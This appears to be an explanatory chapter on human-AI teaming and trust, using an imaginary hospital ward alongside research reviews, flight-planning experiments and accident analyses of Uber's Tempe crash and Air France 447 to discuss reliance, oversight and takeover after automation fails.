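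The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (published by MITRE), organises the research under ten themes, including common ground, adaptability, directing people's attention and helping them explore possible solutions. It provides general requirements that engineers can adapt after interviewing the users of a particular system.

Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing in relation to the process it is working on. For the ward, one requirement might be that the system show, for each patient, whether alerts are on, muted or unavailable, and when that will change. A patient list that shows a bell only beside new alerts would not meet this requirement. If the hospital mutes repeat alerts for eight hours, a nurse starting work at 19:00 could not tell a patient whose alerts were muted from one who had given no cause for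 concern.

Predictability means that people can anticipate what the machine will do well enough to plan around it. In human teams, predictability has to be mutual. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint activity depends on participants' ability to predict one another's attitudes and actions. A hospital ward might require the system to show staff, before each update, examples of patients whom the new version would treat differently.

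A message announcing "improved accuracy" would fail this requirement. Suppose the old model missed ten of every 100 deteriorating patients, all of them with chronic lung disease. The nurses had learned this and caught eight of the ten by checking such patients themselves. The new model misses six, but all six take drugs that slow the heart. The nurses don't expect this and catch one. The ward now misses five patients instead of two, although the model has improved.

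*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review by Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues on a game-like platform. Updates that made the AI more accurate could still make the team perform worse if they disrupted what users had learned about its behaviour. People also found it easier to work with an AI whose errors followed a simple, stable pattern.

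Directability means that people can redirect the machine when they see a need. Christoffersen and Woods add that people must be able to do so fluently. On the ward, a nurse shall be able to change a patient's alert limits within 15 seconds, give a reason and an expiry time, and see the effect at once. The hospital might want a doctor to approve large changes.

A low blood oxygen alert with only two buttons, "accept" and "dismiss", would fail for some patients with chronic lung disease, whose usual oxygen level would be alarming in anyone else. The nurse can dismiss the alert every hour, but she can't record that this level is normal for the patient. A settings page that only the IT department can open wouldn't help her during a night shift.

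Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and can each assume the others have. They must constantly maintain it. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people usually agree to work together without saying so, and rely on subtle signals to show that they are still taking part. They may confirm that they received a message, indicate how they understood it, or show that they are preparing to act.

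The usual "acknowledge" button on a phone merges these signals. A nurse may press it just to stop the noise, but the software records that someone is dealing with the patient and never alerts the charge nurse. The earlier requirement that the system pass on any alert nobody acknowledges within ten minutes has this flaw. A better version would let the nurse answer "seen", "going" or "can't go", show her answer to the charge nurse, and pass the alert on unless she chose "going".

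Human teams in dangerous work often go further and use closed-loop communication, in which the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms it. Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teams*, consider this essential to effective teamwork but note that nobody has investigated its effects when people work with AI. They think it might be disruptive and suit only particularly important or sensitive tasks. Choosing among the three answers takes the nurse one press, as the old button did, so it is a fairly safe place to start.

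Mutual adjustment means that each party changes what it does when the other's situation changes. Hagemann and colleagues describe team members who keep track of one another's work while doing their own and help at their own discretion. On the ward, when a nurse has three open alerts, the system shall offer the next one to a colleague and inform both nurses. A design that raised the alert threshold on busy nights without telling the nurses would fail this requirement, because they would mistake fewer alerts for a calmer ward.

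That design also shows how the principles can conflict. A system that adjusts to everything is hard to predict, and one that displays everything it does takes attention away from patients. Explanations also take attention. In a robotics study reviewed by Kargarnovin and colleagues, explanations helped novices perform better but slowed experts down. Other studies found that teams often preferred AI that explained itself only when it had a particular reason to, such as low confidence or a risky action.

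### An interdependence analysis

A designer can't tell from general principles which facts a nurse needs at which moment. Coactive design tries to work this out from how people and machines depend on each other. *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls this interdependence a critical factor in designing systems of people and software agents, and *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) develops the approach as a way to design support for that interdependence.

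Slides from the research institute IHMC (2017) define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is required when one party can't do its part without the other, and opportunistic when that party could manage alone but would do better with help.

The table below is a small analysis in this manner. It covers the ward's response to a patient who may be deteriorating.

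| Step | Who can do it | Who can help | What they must see or be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | Software, from recorded readings, or the nurse, at the bedside | Each can help the other | The nurse sees which readings the score uses. The software receives new readings and her concerns straight away |
| Check the readings | The nurse or a colleague at the bedside | Software, by pointing out the reading that moved the score | The nurse can mark a reading as false and see the corrected score |
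| Judge the urgency | The nurse or the doctor | Software, by showing the trend | Both see the same score, the time it refers to and the nurse's concern |
| Call for help | The nurse, the charge nurse or software | The doctor, by replying with an arrival time | All of them see who is coming and when. The nurse can cancel the call or make it more urgent |
| Look after the nurse's other patients | Another nurse | The charge nurse, by reassigning patients, and software, by listing what is due | The charge nurse sees that the nurse is busy and can redirect her alerts |

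Checking the readings involves a required dependency, because the software relies on the nurse to put a slipped probe back on a patient's finger. Noticing a change involves a mostly opportunistic dependency, because the nurse and the software can each do it alone but miss different things.

The last step, arranging cover for the nurse's other six patients, is the easiest to overlook. A team that started by dividing up the software's tasks would probably never have listed it, because those patients did not trigger an alert. But without cover, the nurse may not stay long with the patient who did.

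The table also shows where the response depends on one person. If each step had only one possible performer, who was free in time on 80 percent of occasions, all five steps would go ahead promptly only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Adding a second possible performer for each step, equally likely to be free, would raise the chance to 96 percent for each step and 82 percent for all five. This assumes that whether one person is busy is unrelated to whether the other is, so it is too optimistic for nights when the whole ward is busy.

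The quality of an analysis like this is limited by its list of steps. Naikar and colleagues observe that existing models define the interdependencies between people and machines after the tasks are established, but cover the work itself much less. If a patient deteriorates while staff are evacuating the ward, some of the listed steps won't apply and others that staff need will be missing. It therefore makes sense to map the ward's purposes and constraints first, and to repeat the analysis for at least one unusual night.

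### Experiments with AI teammates

Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025. They conclude that better AI is not enough to produce a better team. In some experiments, adding an AI teammate made a team perform worse than people alone, apparently because the burden of coordination outweighed the AI's contribution. In an engineering design experiment, human-AI teams did not necessarily do worse than all-human teams when conditions changed unexpectedly, but their communication increased more sharply, their results varied more, and members judged the team less cohesive.

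The pattern of communication seems to matter more than the amount. In a study of remotely piloted aircraft, effective teams kept a stable order of who spoke to whom, but the exact timing of messages did not distinguish good teams from bad ones. In simulated search and rescue, coordination and people's memory of the AI's actions appeared to improve when the AI briefly explained or confirmed what it was doing. Both findings support the emphasis on common ground.

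Several experiments tested how people and AI should share control. In simulated driving, a program that switched control between a person and an AI only when one of them was about to break a safety rule did better than either alone, and it avoided the instability caused by frequent switching. In a study of responses to cyberattacks, people accepted more machine autonomy in routine phases and wanted less when actions became uncertain or hard to undo. In a simulated pandemic triage, teams felt more engaged and in control when the AI advised and people decided. When the AI had full control, they felt less moral pressure, which the reviewers interpret as disengagement from the ethical stakes.

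People tend to overestimate AI teammates and to assume that an AI that is good at one kind of problem will be good at others. In one study, participants failed to fully learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even with repeated experience and feedback. Training can help, but it has to be suited to working with an AI. A course that taught people to treat the AI as a teammate led to better long-term performance and satisfaction than one that presented it as a tool. Practising teamwork with other people may lower later performance with an AI, because people carry over expectations that don't fit it.

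### From the laboratory to the ward

Games account for 19 percent of the studies in the review, and another 22 percent are not set in a particular industry. Healthcare accounts for 9 percent, or about nine studies. One of those took place in a simulated intensive care unit, where adding an AI agent changed how staff interacted and performed. That setting is much closer to the imaginary ward than a card game is, but staff knew that no patient was at risk.

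The Kargarnovin review did not formally assess the quality of each study, because the methods differed too much for a single scoring system. We therefore can't tell how many of its findings rest on small or weak experiments. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues examined 76 studies and found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work. The National Academies committee found little research on how human-AI teams perform at the limits of the AI's abilities, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

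Some experiments measured reactions to the idea of AI more than to any working system. One compared all-human teams with teams whose members believed their teammates were autonomous agents. Those who believed this viewed their teammates more favourably, and coordinated and communicated more effectively. The result shows that expectations affect teamwork, but not how people would respond to a real product's faults after a month of use.

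A simulation is most informative when it reproduces the cause of the effect being studied. Updates do harm because people have learned how the old version behaves. Nurses who work with a score for years have more time to learn this than volunteers in a game, so the harm could be at least as great on a ward. The benefit of asking people to confirm what an AI is doing may transfer less well, because a volunteer in a rescue simulation has one task, while a nurse has seven patients and each confirmation takes time from them. The driving result relies on safety rules that a program can check in advance. A ward has a few such rules, such as a maximum dose, but none can determine whether a quiet patient is asleep or losing consciousness.

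### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea of machines as teammates, citing the work of Johnson and his colleagues as an example of it. He argues that people and computers are different, and that designers who imitate a human partner neglect what computers do best, such as running complex algorithms, using advanced sensors and displaying large amounts of information. He also wants it to be clear that people are responsible for the outcome. Calling software a partner can obscure this, because a hospital can question or retrain a nurse who ignored a patient but can't hold software to account.

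Shneiderman objects to the levels of automation because a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. He instead treats them as two separate dimensions and usually aims for a high level of both. For example, a phone camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the user sees the result before taking the picture and can tap the screen to change the focus.

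Shneiderman's medical example is a pump that delivers pain relief after surgery. A simple drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A pump that chooses doses from sensor readings is more automated, but the patient has no say, and sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for another dose, and prevents an overdose by ignoring the trigger for six to ten minutes after each dose and limiting the total. He prefers a fourth, which keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, and explains to patients why there is a limit. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps.

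He allows exceptions for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, and for activities such as playing the piano, which people want to do themselves. He argues for combining high control with high automation and gives examples, but he presents no experiments that compare this combination with a team-based design. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. He also leaves open how people will keep their skills and stay vigilant when they seldom have to act, which would be a problem for the staff watching hundreds of pumps.

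One reply to Shneiderman is that teaming doesn't require anyone to mistake a machine for a person. Naikar and colleagues, who explicitly decline to equate machines with humans, use "collaborative" to mean that people and machines solve problems together, rather than people watching machines and stepping in when something goes wrong. With this definition, much of the dispute is about vocabulary. Shneiderman recommends continuous displays, feedback on every action and steps that users can quickly reverse, which would all help make the ward's software observable and directable.

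Hagemann and colleagues' position is harder to reconcile with Shneiderman's. They want AI agents to have decision authority of their own, which would shift between people and machines as the situation changed, and to act without waiting for instructions when necessary. On a hospital ward, this could mean an agent that slows a patient's infusion because the nurse is busy elsewhere. Shneiderman would presumably allow this only within limits that people had set and tested, and only if the nurse could see and reverse it.

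The experiments don't settle whether AI should be presented as a teammate. The training study supports doing so, but Kargarnovin and colleagues suggest that people benefited from explicit strategies for coordination and clear expectations, which a course could teach without calling the AI a teammate. Another study in their review supports Shneiderman's caution. After a failure, people judged a very human-like AI that admitted its mistakes to be less competent than a less human-like one, possibly because its manner had led them to expect more.

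If a hospital calls its software a "teammate", nurses may expect it to notice things that nobody has entered in the record. Calling it a "tool" carries the opposite risk, since people rarely think to tell a tool that a patient's condition has changed. A hospital could avoid both problems by teaching nurses what the software needs from them, what it can't detect and who has the final say over each action.

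## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A nurse who knows what the ward's early-warning score can't detect still has to decide whether to act on each alert. People tend to call this a question of trust, a word they often use for three different things. Trustworthiness is how well the system does a particular job in particular conditions. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output.

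Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. A nurse may trust an alert but not act on it because she is holding up a patient who is about to fall. Her colleague may think the score behind the alert is worthless but still visit every patient it flags because hospital policy requires it. Neither nurse's behaviour shows whether the score is trustworthy.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the machine also affect what people do.

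Ritchie's *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds* describes 1,232 flights for which airline dispatchers could choose a plan that avoided contrails, the condensation trails that add to global warming. The plans cut contrails by almost two thirds on the flights that followed them, but dispatchers chose them only 15 percent of the time, partly because they were busy. A survey of the dispatchers' trust in the plans could have missed this reason.

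### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

Trust should match a system's capability in each kind of case, not only on average. Suppose the score is right about 90 percent of patients with infections but only 60 percent of those with chronic lung disease, and the ward has equal numbers of both. A nurse who expects it to be right 75 percent of the time is correct about the average, but trusts it too little for patients with infections and too much for those with lung disease. Her trust has poor resolution, because large differences in capability hardly affect it.

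Trust can also be more or less specific. A nurse whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the software's oxygen trend but not its overall prediction. If her trust had high temporal specificity, it would drop when the laboratory computer went down and recover when results came back.

People base trust on a system's performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). Trust with only one of these bases is fragile. A nurse who knows only how the score has performed may stop trusting it after two bad nights, but one who also knows that it reuses old blood results can tell which nights to be wary of.

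In the experiments that Lee and See review, trust depended heavily on a system's worst behaviour. A small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people relied even on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. When a system started out unreliable and then improved, people went on trusting it less, possibly because those who distrust a system don't use it and so never see that it has improved. A hospital that switches on a rough early version to let staff get used to it therefore risks lasting distrust.

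### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it when one should not. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

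Abuse of automation happens when designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who must work with the result. An example would be a hospital that cut a night nurse because the software was "watching" the patients. The cut would probably cause misuse as well, because the remaining nurses would have less time to check.

Researchers often attribute misuse to automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. The bias can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the system gave no alert. People with other work to do, such as a nurse with seven patients, miss failures more easily. According to Lee and See, people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, but people who had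 several tasks and a highly reliable system detected fewer. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern.

### Four possible outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. Suppose two junior doctors, Anna and Ben, each assess the same 100 patients using software that advises either an urgent visit or waiting. The software is right for 80 of the patients. A doctor who rejects its advice chooses the other option.

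| The advice is | The doctor | Outcome | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Appropriate reliance | 78 | 62 |
| Right | Rejects it | Under-reliance | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong | Follows it | Over-reliance | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Appropriate rejection | 2 | 18 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that a person rejects. Anna's rates are 90 percent and 2.5 percent, and Ben's are 10 percent and 22.5 percent. Yet each doctor makes the right decision for 80 patients, which is no better than the software alone.

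If p is the share of advice that is right, O the over-reliance rate and U the under-reliance rate, the share of right decisions is

p × (1 − U) + (1 − p) × (1 − O)

The doctors' results would no longer be identical if the software changed and their habits did not. If an influenza wave reduced p to 50 percent, Anna would be right for 54 percent of patients and Ben for 84 percent. If a new version raised p to 95 percent, Anna would be right for 93 percent and Ben for 78 percent.

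On a real ward, the table is hard to fill in. If a nurse acts on a correct alert and the patient never gets worse, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record. Reliance is also often a matter of degree. For example, a doctor may come a little sooner because of a score without treating it as decisive.

### A flight planner that treated forecasts as facts

The two rates don't show why someone followed bad advice. To look for the reasons, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to think aloud while they planned routes around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned each pilot one of three versions of a planning program, and all the pilots worked through the same four cases.

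In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival times. The on-request version also let them ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both tools and displayed a suggested route as soon as a case began.

The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the software would give poor advice. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, and the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose that route, as did three of the ten with the on-request version and one of the ten who could only sketch.

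Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same study, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, and if the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time.

The first case provides stronger evidence, although every route the pilots considered was reasonable. Nine of ten pilots in both the on-request and the automatic group took the computer's route, which passed close to a storm. Only two of the ten sketchers did, and six stayed farther away. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The sketchers had to choose their route one leg at a time, so they looked closely at the point where it came near the storm and considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong.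 Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national map and thought it seemed fine.

Layton and colleagues found "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers. Several of the pilots with suggestions worked out a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and chose the computer's suggestion without asking how certain its forecast was. One said afterwards he would have preferred the western route.

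Pilots without suggestions had other problems. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south into headwinds, so they used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. Everyone with the automatic version went north. In the third case, one sketcher went all the way round the storm and used 24 percent more fuel than he would have on the western route.

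The team ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993). Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can change how they understand the situation, as well as which option they choose. If that holds on a ward, a nurse who sees a reassuring score before she sees the patient may notice less at the bedside.

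### Trust at work

The pilots spent about three hours on the study and had no passengers. Stephen Dorton and his colleagues have instead asked people, including some in intelligence work, about AI they use in their jobs. The ELATE questions for development teams grew out of this research.

For *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) interviewed eight AI users, four from defence and intelligence, three from aviation and one from healthcare. Each described one incident in which they gained or lost trust in a system. The researchers added 29 cases from Dorton's earlier studies, which used nearly the same method, and 30 from a public database of AI incidents.

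One interviewee described a new version of a system that no longer showed the raw data. Users had been looking for small signals in those data to see what the AI was missing, and the change angered many of them. This was their own way of calibrating their trust, and the designers may not have known about it when they removed the data. Other people work around a tool they distrust, or refuse to use it however well it performs. Dorton and Stanley also note that people can trust some parts of a work system while distrusting others, which fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity.

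These cases show how trust can change but not how often it does, because people remember dramatic incidents and the database covers only incidents that harmed someone. Trust can also stay high until it is too late to prevent harm. One case in the database is the death of a driver who had earlier expressed high trust in an autonomous vehicle.

*Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly, and recommends more naturalistic methods, which study people in their real work. In the imaginary case of the doctor delayed by an out-of-date score at 01:30, for example, the decision to wait depended on the doctor's relative trust in the score and the nurse. A questionnaire about the nurse's trust in the software would have missed this.

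Trust also depends on the rest of the organisation. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip shape people's trust in a system, sometimes before they have used it. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) relates trust to two trends, more capable automation and flatter organisations. In a flatter organisation, more people probably have to decide for themselves whom and what to rely on. Including all these influences in a study makes it harder to establish which one changed someone's behaviour.

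### Explanations, confidence displays and judging first

In their review *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI's after-the-fact explanations can be incomplete or misleading, and that people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. An explanation may therefore just make bad advice more convincing, although developers often hope it will help people rely on AI more sensibly.

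The same review reports that teams do best when people actively question an AI's recommendations. In clinical settings, people and AI together outperformed either alone when clinicians had learned to question the output and the system gave evidence for it. Because the training and the evidence were combined, the effect of the evidence alone is unclear. In joint activity testing with nurses, annotations on an AI's predictions had only a weak effect.

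Confidence displays have some support from older experiments. In one that Lee and See cite, the brightness of each source on a screen indicated its reliability, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight. In another, pilots divided their attention better between a tool's predictions of aircraft movements and the raw data when they knew the tool was imperfect. But Gonzalez and colleagues note that AI can fail with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. If the laboratory changed its units overnight, the ward's software might show 95 percent confidence in scores that were all too low. Confidence displays are therefore likely to help least at the edge of the competence envelope.

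The finding about early suggestions is a reason to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The flight-planning experiments support this only indirectly, because the sketchers never received a suggestion to compare with their own route. One sketcher also chose the dangerous route without help from the computer.

On the ward, nurses can't make a first judgement before an alert, because the alert brings them to the patient. They could instead record a quick judgement at each round of readings, before the new score appears. At 15 seconds per patient, with 28 patients and three rounds, this would take 21 minutes of nursing time a night. That might be worthwhile if the judgements also reached the doctor, but a hospital would have to try it to find out.

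A different approach is to rely less on finished recommendations and more on continuous support, which helps people while they are still working out what to do. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) cites research that attributes inappropriate reliance partly to AI systems that give a complete recommendation without supporting the rest of the decision process. Layton and colleagues had made a related proposal that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them. They warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

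Occasionally giving the task back to people may also help. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people who took over an engine-monitoring task for ten minutes were much better at detecting automation failures afterwards. Taking over periodically could slow the loss of skill too. None of these remedies has strong enough evidence for a hospital to adopt it without testing. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone is mixed and highly dependent on context.

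### Should designers try to raise trust?

Developers have a good reason to want more trust, which Dorton and Stanley call critical to adoption, because a score that nobody acts on can't help a patient. But Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, and Ben's figures show why. If a training campaign persuaded him to follow half of the advice he now rejects, he would follow nine more pieces of right advice and nine more of wrong. He would still make the right decision for 80 patients, but his over-reliance rate would rise from 10 to 55 percent.

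Raising a person's trust in all of an AI's advice improves accuracy only if more than half of the advice they now reject is right. Even then, it can do harm because some mistakes are worse than others. For example, leaving a deteriorating patient until morning does far more harm than making an unnecessary visit.

Trust is also easy to raise in ways that have no obvious link to what a system can do. Studies that Lee and See cite found that people trusted websites more when they had cool colours, a balanced layout and real photographs. A vendor aiming for a higher trust rating could therefore achieve it by improving the colour scheme. Raising trust makes sense when a hospital has evidence that its staff reject good advice, and even then the safest method is to show them when the advice is good.

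Trust ratings may also be poor predictors of what staff will do. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19 percent, although the questionnaire's name suggests that high scorers would detect fewer.

Measuring trust can be useful despite this objection. Lee and Moray (1994) built a model of how trust and reliance change over time, and it accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance on automation. Part of this fit may reflect inertia, since people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. The study also followed operators through a task, which is very different from giving them one general questionnaire after a training day.

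A hospital would learn more by recording which alerts staff act on, checking as well as it can which alerts were right, and then interviewing staff about the cases that went wrong. If nurses ignore correct alerts mainly on nights when two colleagues are off sick, persuading them to trust the score more won't help.

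## Takeover and recovery when the AI fails

Even nurses who know when to trust the score will sometimes have to work without it, because the software has stopped or they have realised it is wrong. Safety plans often cover this with a sentence such as "if the system fails, staff will assess patients manually". This is a claim about the design, and it is true only if staff find out about the failure, still know how to do the software's job and have time to do it. A hospital needs evidence that all three conditions hold, just as it needs evidence of the model's accuracy.

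### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why such claims often fail. Engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but they can't automate everything. The operator must do the rest, including taking over when the automatic system goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may also overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Some people worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had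 once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to make the first decisions with very little information.

Automation takes away operators' practice and their awareness of the current state of the process, but they need both when they have to take over a process that is already behaving strangely. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Better automation worsens the problem because operators practice even less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

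Watching for failures is no easier. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

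Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on scattered studies. It gives no figures for how quickly skills fade or how often takeovers fail, so a designer still has to estimate whether a particular takeover is feasible.

### Four steps against the clock

A person who takes over has to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and act. The total time for these four steps has to be shorter than the time available.

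Suppose the ward's software freezes on a night with only two nurses, just as a patient starts to deteriorate. Treatment will work well if a nurse reaches the patient within 90 minutes. The table compares three designs, using invented times in minutes.

| Step | Old scores stay on screen | Alarm sounds | Alarm sounds and software lists the eight patients at highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 | 1 | 1 |
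| Understand | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Decide whom to see first | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Check the patients | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 79 | 25 |

With the first design, the nurses may reach the patient an hour too late, however skilled they are. The alarm brings the total under 90 minutes but leaves a margin of only 11 minutes, which one patient's fall could use up. The list helps if the deteriorating patient is on it, but the other 20 patients may still wait up to 75 minutes.

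Average response times can be misleading. If drivers have four seconds to take over and one in five needs longer, one takeover in five will fail, even if the average response time is three seconds. Designers should therefore compare the time needed for a slow takeover with the time available in a fast failure.

### Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

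| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
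| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system didn't alert her when the pause began.

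The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This operator was streaming a television show and had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone. The takeover failed at the first step because she didn't notice the pedestrian in time.

The alert came far too late for the operator to stop the car. When the system had warned her nineteen minutes earlier that it was disengaging, she had taken three seconds to take control. Stopping the car would have taken another 2.1 seconds of full braking. The alert would therefore have had to come about 5.1 seconds before impact, when the system had only just detected an object and didn't predict that it would cross the car's path.

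A later warning could still have reduced the harm. The classification began to alternate rapidly 3.8 seconds before impact. If the system had treated this as a sign that the classification was unreliable and warned the operator, a three-second response would have left 0.8 seconds for braking. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the pedestrian at 20 to 25 mph instead of 39. But classifications probably change often in city traffic, so such a warning might also have produced many false alarms.

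In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, Cummings argues that two design decisions led directly to the death: not alerting the operator when the system struggled to identify the pedestrian, and not detecting that the operator was distracted. The NTSB found a wider set of causes, including the operator's distraction and Uber's weak oversight. It called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

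An automatic fallback might have worked better than any person. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car stopped in time or slowed considerably.

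Uber later removed the braking pause, kept Volvo's system on and restored the second operator. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds, and it required a break after two hours in the driver's seat, which is four times the limit from the vigilance experiments. Driving offers more to look at than a quiet display does, but the chime probably does much to keep operators attentive for that long.

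### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board, according to AeroSafety World (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had already put two copilots at the controls and left the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

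Unlike the operator in Tempe, the copilots were flying the aircraft almost immediately, but they had difficulty understanding it. *Final Report* (2012), a presentation by the French accident investigators, BEA, lists what followed: control inputs that destabilised the flight path, the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and late recognition that the aircraft had deviated from its path.

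AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither copilot had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. The aircraft left its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly safely) less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected and before the captain returned.

The copilots had under a minute to interpret conflicting instruments, choose a procedure and do a kind of flying they had not been trained for. The plant operators Bainbridge described took at least 15 minutes to get a feel for a process that was usually running normally. A louder alarm would have helped the operator in Tempe if it had come early enough, but the copilots needed practice and help with diagnosis.

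The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but it is a single case that investigators studied because it ended in disaster. It can't show how often crews cope with the same fault, or which skills the copilots had lost and which they had never learned.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

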